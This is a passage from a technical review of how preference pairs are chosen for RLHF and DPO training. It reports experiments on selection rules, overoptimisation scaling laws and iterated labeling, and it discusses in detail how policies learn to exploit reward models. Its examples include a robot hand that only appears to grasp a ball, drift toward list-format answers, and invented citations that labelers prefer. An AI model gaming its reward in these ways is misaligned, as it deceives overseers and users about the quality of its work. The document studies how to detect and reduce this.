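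*ActiveUltraFeedback* used responses from the same 30 models throughout and none from the model in training, so it tests selection without policy drift.

The paper introduces two rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. Both use the same lower and upper reward estimates as its version of double Thompson sampling. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response and picks the highest, as double Thompson sampling does, then redraws the scores and picks the lowest. DeltaUCB deterministically picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper estimate and the other's lower estimate, which is the pair where one response could most plausibly win by a wide margin.

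Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2 ± 0.5, B has 0 ± 0.5, and C has -0.5 ± 2. DeltaUCB compares A with C, because A's reward could be as high as 2.5 and C's as low as -2.5. The version of infomax in this experiment picks the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities. It compares B with C, where B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 12% to 95%. A's chance of beating C ranges only from 50% to 99%.

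The table gives each rule's improvement over the untrained model in two tests. The first is the average score, after training with DPO, on four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and chat. The second is RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model trained on the same data recognises good responses. The untrained scores were 0.506 and 0.290. The last column gives the AI judge's average scores, out of 5, for the winning and losing responses.

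| Rule | Four benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | Winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 and 3.56 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 and 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 and 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86 and 4.68 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 and 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 and 2.11 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as designed. But they compared these responses with each other, and training on those pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs. This supports the earlier argument that low regret is the wrong goal when paid annotators supply the labels.

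With DPO, training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better benchmark scores than training on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage also held for three other sets of prompts. DRTS beat random choice on all four benchmarks, but more than half of its lead came from the chat benchmark.

The advantage for reward models is much less certain. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random choice in the table. The benchmark gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but stayed well above random choice. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept those that did best on these tests, while random choice had no such settings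 to tune.

DRTS's lead over random choice also varied with the training method. It was 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO that use the same kind of labels. Scores with SimPO varied by about 0.015 between runs, so DRTS's lead there could easily be chance. These comparisons used the full dataset, and random choice needed most of that data to catch up, so DRTS may still save labels with SimPO when the budget is small.

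A more basic objection to counting these results as a saving of human labels is that if a rule picks pairs with an obvious winner, a developer may not need human labels for them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* includes a baseline that always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and counts the larger model's response as better. Without any labels, this baseline scored +0.137 on the four benchmarks with DPO, higher than any rule in the table. It did badly on RewardBench 2, at +0.100, and did worse than random choice with IPO and SimPO. So labels do help, but perhaps not mainly on the easiest pairs.

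Most of the computing cost comes from generating all the responses in the pool, which took about 600 hours of processor time. Running the selection took another 32. With random choice, one could pick the two models in advance and generate only their responses, which would take roughly 40 hours. At $3 an hour, the difference is about 3 cents per label, again small compared with the price of a human comparison.

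### Why the language-model results differ

The three language-model experiments differ in almost everything except the question they ask:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Current policy | Current policy | 30 fixed models |
| Main rule | Ensemble variance | Policy entropy, then reward gap | Large plausible reward gap |
| Training | Separate reward model | DPO | DPO, IPO and SimPO |
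| Yardstick | Labeler's win rate | Labeler's win rate and seven benchmarks | Four benchmarks and RewardBench 2 |

The pool of responses probably explains why seeking large gaps worked in one experiment and failed in another. The 30 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so most prompts had some very good and some very bad responses. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the benchmark gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 0.090. Responses from a single policy are likely to be more alike than those from 15 different large models. Choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps may then mostly select pairs whose gap the reward model has overestimated. This would help explain why Oh and colleagues got poor results from choosing pairs by reward gap, and it is a reason not to expect a sixfold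 saving from DRTS when the candidates come from the current policy.

The pool can also explain the conflicting results for infomax. Among 30 models of very different quality, the ensemble's uncertainty was highest for the small, erratic ones. Infomax therefore chose their responses for labeling, and even the winning responses averaged only 3.67. The responses of a single policy vary less in quality, so there are fewer bad ones for infomax to keep selecting. The two versions of infomax also measure uncertainty differently, one by the variance across an ensemble and the other by the width of an interval.

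DPO makes the problem with infomax worse, because it trains the policy on the labeled pairs themselves. Comparing two mediocre responses may give useful information about what people prefer, but it also pushes the policy toward one of them. With a separate reward model, the labels only have to improve that model's scores, and the policy can then train on other responses. The results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* fit this explanation. Infomax did worse than random choice with DPO. For training a reward model, it did about as well as random choice, with a lead of 0.019, just under the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a separate reward model and could not make it competitive.

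The conclusions also depend on how the methods are evaluated. On RewardBench 2 alone, DRTS and DeltaUCB would look little better than random choice after five runs, but on the chat benchmark alone they would look several times better. The earlier experiments by Melo, Shen, Zhao and Jun, and their colleagues mostly measured how well reward models predict or rank responses from a fixed pool. The gains they found may not carry over to a policy that trains against the reward model and starts producing responses unlike those in the pool.

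The Google DeepMind experiment's comparison of infomax with random pairs is the most relevant to a developer facing policy drift, because it is the only one of the three that combines a changing pool, a separate reward model and a rule based on disagreement. The result favours selection, but the comparison has no repeated runs or human labelers, and no stated saving in labels. A replication with five runs each of infomax and random choice, at about 20,000 labels per run, would need about 200,000 labels. Human labels would cost at least $200,000, which may be why nobody seems to have published such a replication.

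## Checking whether selection resists reward hacking

A selection rule can reduce the number of labels needed and still leave errors in the reward model that the policy can exploit. How many labels it saves depends on how quickly the reward model becomes accurate on most responses, but reward hacking requires only one kind of response that the model badly overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which the starting policy produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one, which is the least acceptable of the three. It looks reliable on ordinary samples, but training the policy against it makes the worst output more common.

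Studies of selection rules mostly leave this question open. Zhao and Jun say they do not know how their gains in reward-model accuracy affect the final policy, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* warns that stronger reward models may increase the risk of reward hacking.

### Measuring reward hacking

In simulations, researchers save the policy at regular intervals and test each saved version on the same held-out prompts. They plot the average reward-model and gold scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. Both scores usually rise at first. If the reward-model score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model. A selection rule resists reward hacking if the gold score peaks higher, or starts to fall later, than it does when the same number of pairs are chosen at random. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence matters because a policy that has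 barely changed has had little chance to exploit the reward model.

The result can depend on the gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) judged the same policies with a large reward model fitted to the same human labels and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that had not seen those labels. Reward hacking was more apparent with PaLM 2 as the judge, presumably because the large reward model shared some errors with the smaller reward models used to optimize the policies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out reward models from different families. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but at -0.21 on open-ended prompts. An experiment on open-ended writing should therefore use more than one gold model.

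A full curve would cost too much with human labelers, but a developer can check a few points on it. At each point, people compare responses from the current policy with those from the starting policy. If the reward model predicts that the current policy will win 85 of 100 comparisons and people choose it in only 60, the 25-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 10 points. The developer should also test the highest-scoring of, say, 16 responses to each prompt, since training pushes the policy toward responses like these.

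Even without reward hacking, true reward normally rises less than the score. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting high scores then also selects high noise, so on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. True reward still rises with the score in this case. A clearer warning of reward hacking is that people's preference for the current policy starts to fall while its score keeps rising.

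### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted formulas to these plots. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score is approximately

best-of-N sampling: d × (α - β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α - β × log d)

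α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning reaches its peak of about 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20, and all the gain is gone by about 148. Lowering β to 0.35 raises the peak to about 2.2 and moves it to a KL divergence of 41. Larger reward models had lower values of β.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula with N up to 1,000 and used it to correctly predict results up to 60,000. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. More labels helped, but making four passes over the same labels did not. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

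They used the second formula to predict the benefit of collecting fresh labels in k rounds. If each round covers an equal share of the distance d, the gold score increases by

β × d × log k

In the example, at a KL divergence of 20, two rounds add about 1.2 and four rounds add about 2.5. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same, so every round needs a reward model as good as the first. A developer with a fixed budget cannot assume this, because more rounds mean fewer new labels in each.

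*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Training without a separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues had not found. With M labels and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

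√(min(log M, K))

In the paper's model, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of n responses beats the average by an amount that grows as √(log n). Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 would therefore raise the attainable gain by only about 15%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well. They used best-of-N sampling and reweighted sampled responses, and did not train policies.

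Aouad and colleagues assume in their theory that the pairs do not depend on earlier labels. That excludes most selection rules, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. The formula is still useful as a baseline. If selection resists reward hacking, the gold score should peak higher than it would with M random pairs.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated collection directly. The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version eight times and varied three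 choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | All so far, the latest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds | Using all labels worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Source of the score | Latest reward model, mean or minimum over all rounds' models, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and minimum improved most with larger ones |
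| Start of each policy run | Original policy, last round's policy, or a blend | Starting from the original policy was most robust |

After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each run restarted from the original policy, the fourth-round policies' gold scores stayed above zero even at that divergence, whichever labels the reward model used. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

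The version that used only the latest labels is the best evidence for on-policy collection. Its reward model had 1,000 labels in both the first and fourth rounds, yet the policy avoided the collapse. The number of labels cannot explain this improvement, so it must come largely from labeling a later policy's responses.

Keeping all the labels worked better still and required no extra ones. A policy restarted from the original produces the early kinds of response again as it trains, and the old labels cover those. This supports keeping old labels when preferences have not changed. But the experiment had no version that used all 4,000 labels on the starting policy's responses, so it does not measure the full advantage of spreading a fixed budget over rounds.

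Policies trained from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had become less varied, which left little variation for training to learn from. Blending the policy's parameters with those of its starting point gave steady improvement but did not recover the worst runs. The KL penalty was very weak, at 0.0001, so continuing from the previous policy may be safer with a stronger one. Continuing helped in the importance-weighting experiments of Ackermann and colleagues.

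Wolf and colleagues labeled whatever pairs the policy produced, so their experiment supports using fresh labels and restarts but does not test a selection rule. Their models were also very small by current standards.

### When an exploit is too rare to label

On-policy labels can correct an exploit only after it becomes common enough to reach labelers. Suppose a share p of the policy's responses use the exploit, and the two responses in each pair are independent. The chance that exactly one of them uses it is 2p(1 - p). For 500 random pairs, the expected numbers are:

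| Share of responses using the exploit | Pairs in which exactly one does |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 2% | 20 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 99% | 10 |

At 0.01%, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 500 labels compares the exploit with a normal response. The labels on the untrained Pong agent had the same weakness, since they probably included few won points. At 2%, if people reject the exploit in 18 of the 20 pairs, those labels are good evidence that the reward model scores the exploit too high.

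Under the formula for the best policy with β = 1, the exploit rises from 0.01% to 2% of responses when its score leads by 5.3 points, and to half when it leads by 9.2. The exploit is therefore common enough to label but does not yet dominate over a fairly wide range of leads. Beyond that range, random pairs become less useful again, and pairing the current policy's responses with older ones restores the contrast.

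An exploit that spreads during training does no harm to users if the developer catches it before release. The developer can label the bad policy's responses, correct the reward model, and restart training from the original policy.

A developer may also be able to find the exploit before it spreads. If the exploit does get the highest score, the developer can generate 1,000 responses to each of 500 prompts and, for each prompt, send labelers the top-scoring response paired with a random one. Even if only 0.01% of responses contain the exploit, about 48 of the 500 pairs would include it. Generating half a million responses takes computing time but doesn't require more labels.

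Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, develop a related method called envelope sampling. It corrects an automatic judge, which plays the role of the reward model:

1. Train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample responses from the trial policy and keep some of them, favouring the ones it gives less often.
3. Have experts rate these responses, and use the ratings to correct the judge.
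4. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

Their theory includes a toy model with 100 bad outputs that the judge overrates. If these together make up 0.01% of the starting policy's output, then with 95% confidence, even 700,000 labels on that policy's responses would leave more than a tenth of the trained policy's output bad. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 labels would fix every error. The difference is this large partly because each label in the toy model corrects only the exact output that an expert rated. A real reward model would generalise from one bad output to others like it.

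In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the starting policy's responses did not. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of responses to label affects reward hacking. However, the experts rated single outputs instead of comparing pairs, and part of the benefit may come just from labeling a trained policy's responses, as Wolf and colleagues did. The method's guarantee also assumes that human judgment stays within a certain distance of the judge's scores, an assumption developers usually cannot verify.

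### Does disagreement find exploits first?

A disagreement rule could detect a rare exploit early if some reward models overrate it and others do not. Eisenstein and colleagues found many such differences. They pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds and fitted five reward models to each, giving 25 for every task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out human labels but disagreed about the highest-scoring responses. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as the policy drifted, especially with a weak KL penalty.

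Reward models that shared their pretraining were much more alike than those pretrained separately, and when one overrated a response, the others often did too. Ensembles whose heads share one large network take less compute but have the same weakness.

Even separate pretraining did not prevent every exploit. In the chatbot experiment, about 8% of the responses in the human-labeled data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When training rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the ensemble's members gave the changed outputs higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and that epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness.

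The ensembles scored responses rather than choosing comparisons, but a rule that chooses comparisons by ensemble disagreement would also miss an undeserved bonus that every member gives to long lists.

Afrin and Shihab put this in mathematical form. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part. With J models,

error variance of their average = shared variance + independent variance / J

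expected disagreement = (J - 1) / J × independent variance

For five models, two cases show the problem:

| Shared variance | Independent variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The disagreement rule prioritizes the responses in the bottom row, although averaging has already removed most of their error. The responses in the top row have five times the error but one tenth of the disagreement. No calculation on the same scores can identify the error that the models share. If every model overrates lists by 1 point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were 1 point better. Distinguishing these two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

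*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy approaches the right one, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that is optimal for their biased average.

Shared errors are especially harmful when the ensemble also supplies labels. *AERO* (2026) sends prompts with high disagreement to a trusted labeler. For the remaining prompts, the ensemble itself labels the pairs whose winner it predicts with confidence. Training on these predicted winners can reinforce a mistake, as with ADPO.

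Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test of disagreement-based selection. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO for three rounds, using either prompts with high disagreement or the same number of random prompts. In three paired runs, the model trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher with a held-out judge by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.023 to 0.069. With only three pairs of runs, their exact two-sided test could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

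Afrin and Shihab had not yet run several planned controls. One was to compare the selected prompts with random groups matched for length, initial reward and the size of the training updates, because any of these could explain a gain. Another was to compare the ensemble's average score with its minimum. They also did no human evaluation. The ensemble's average supplied all the preference labels, so any error its members shared went into the training data. The experiment therefore could not show whether independent labels on disputed pairs would correct an exploit.

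Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, search for disagreement more actively. One language model writes a response, and another learns to write an alternative on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees. The first model learns to write responses that make this difficult, so that the search does not depend on weaknesses in one fixed set of responses. On held-out prompts, training increased the share of comparisons with both high disagreement and a prediction that a simulated labeler judged wrong. This supports using disagreement to find some errors, though Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble's members can also agree on a wrong answer. Once an error is found, more work is needed to stop the policy from exploiting it.

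### Comparing the rules

No published experiment seems to compare uncertainty-based, disagreement-based and coverage-based selection with random choice by plotting gold scores against KL divergence. The available evidence is indirect and differs for each approach.

There is almost no evidence on whether uncertainty-based selection resists reward hacking. An entropy rule can expose a pair that the reward model wrongly scores as tied, but it passes over an exploit that the model confidently overrates. Oh and colleagues tested a different kind of rule, and Gemma-2B's collapses gave only weak evidence that it offered protection.

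Disagreement-based selection has somewhat more support. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the simulated labeler judged the final policies, so exploiting the learned reward model should have lowered their win rates. Policies trained on infomax pairs kept improving. But the version with random pairs used the same fix for collapses, so the continued improvement does not show that infomax prevents reward hacking.

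For coverage-based selection, Shen and colleagues ran the closest test, in which D-optimal selection led to the best choices from 500 responses. By the standard formula, log N - (N - 1)/N, best-of-500 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.2. This does test optimisation against the reward model, but only mildly compared with the KL divergences of 50 to 200 at which Wolf and colleagues saw the largest differences. The responses also came from fixed models, so no policy could drift toward new errors.

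A direct comparison would be affordable with small models. Wolf and colleagues report about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each four-round run, plus 18 hours to score the results. Testing four ways of choosing pairs, with eight runs each, would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly $5,000 at $3 an hour. All four should start with the same labels and draw candidates in the same way. The experiment should also include an exploit that all the reward models share, because without one it would overstate how well choosing pairs by disagreement works.

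### Random pairs as an audit

Selection rules can miss the same errors as the reward model because they rely on its scores, its features or an ensemble. Choosing pairs at random from the current policy avoids this weakness, so a developer who labels random pairs to test calibration can also use them to check for exploits.

An audit of 200 pairs contains 400 responses, so it has a 98% chance of including at least one example of an exploit that appears in 1% of the policy's responses, but only a 33% chance if the exploit appears in 0.1%. The audit is therefore likely to catch exploits that have started to spread, but checking high-scoring samples is a better way to look for rarer ones.

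The audit can reveal an exploit even when the overall error rate is low. If 1% of responses use the exploit, only about four of the 200 pairs would include it, and four confident errors would barely change the average. The developer should read the pairs on which the reward model was confidently wrong and look for something they have in common. Labelers can help by noting why they rejected a response.

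Reserving about a tenth of the labels for an audit, such as 200 in a round of 2,000, is a reasonable default, although no experiment has established how much to reserve. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, using 10% fewer labels would lower the attainable gain by less than 1%, but the formula does not cover pairs chosen by a selection rule. The audit pairs can also be added to the training data afterwards.

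### Errors that labelers share

An audit compares the reward model with the labelers, so it cannot reveal the labelers' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues identify this as the main limitation of their experiments, in which the gold model's answer is correct by definition. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball without grasping it, because the people watching the clips chose what looked like success.

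More labels make this kind of error worse. If labelers consistently prefer a confident answer with an invented citation, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, with narrower error bars and more agreement among the ensemble's members. Uncertainty and disagreement rules then stop selecting these comparisons. A coverage rule may request more of them, but the labelers will make the same mistake.

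A developer can get better judgment on a few pairs by sending part of the audit to people with more time, relevant expertise or access to the sources, and comparing their answers with the ordinary labels. For medical answers, doctors could check 50 pairs that non-specialist contractors have already labeled. If the doctors consistently reverse one kind of choice, the developer needs to change the guidelines or the labelers. The developer should also replace the old labels on that kind of choice or give them less weight, because they are wrong even if they are recent.
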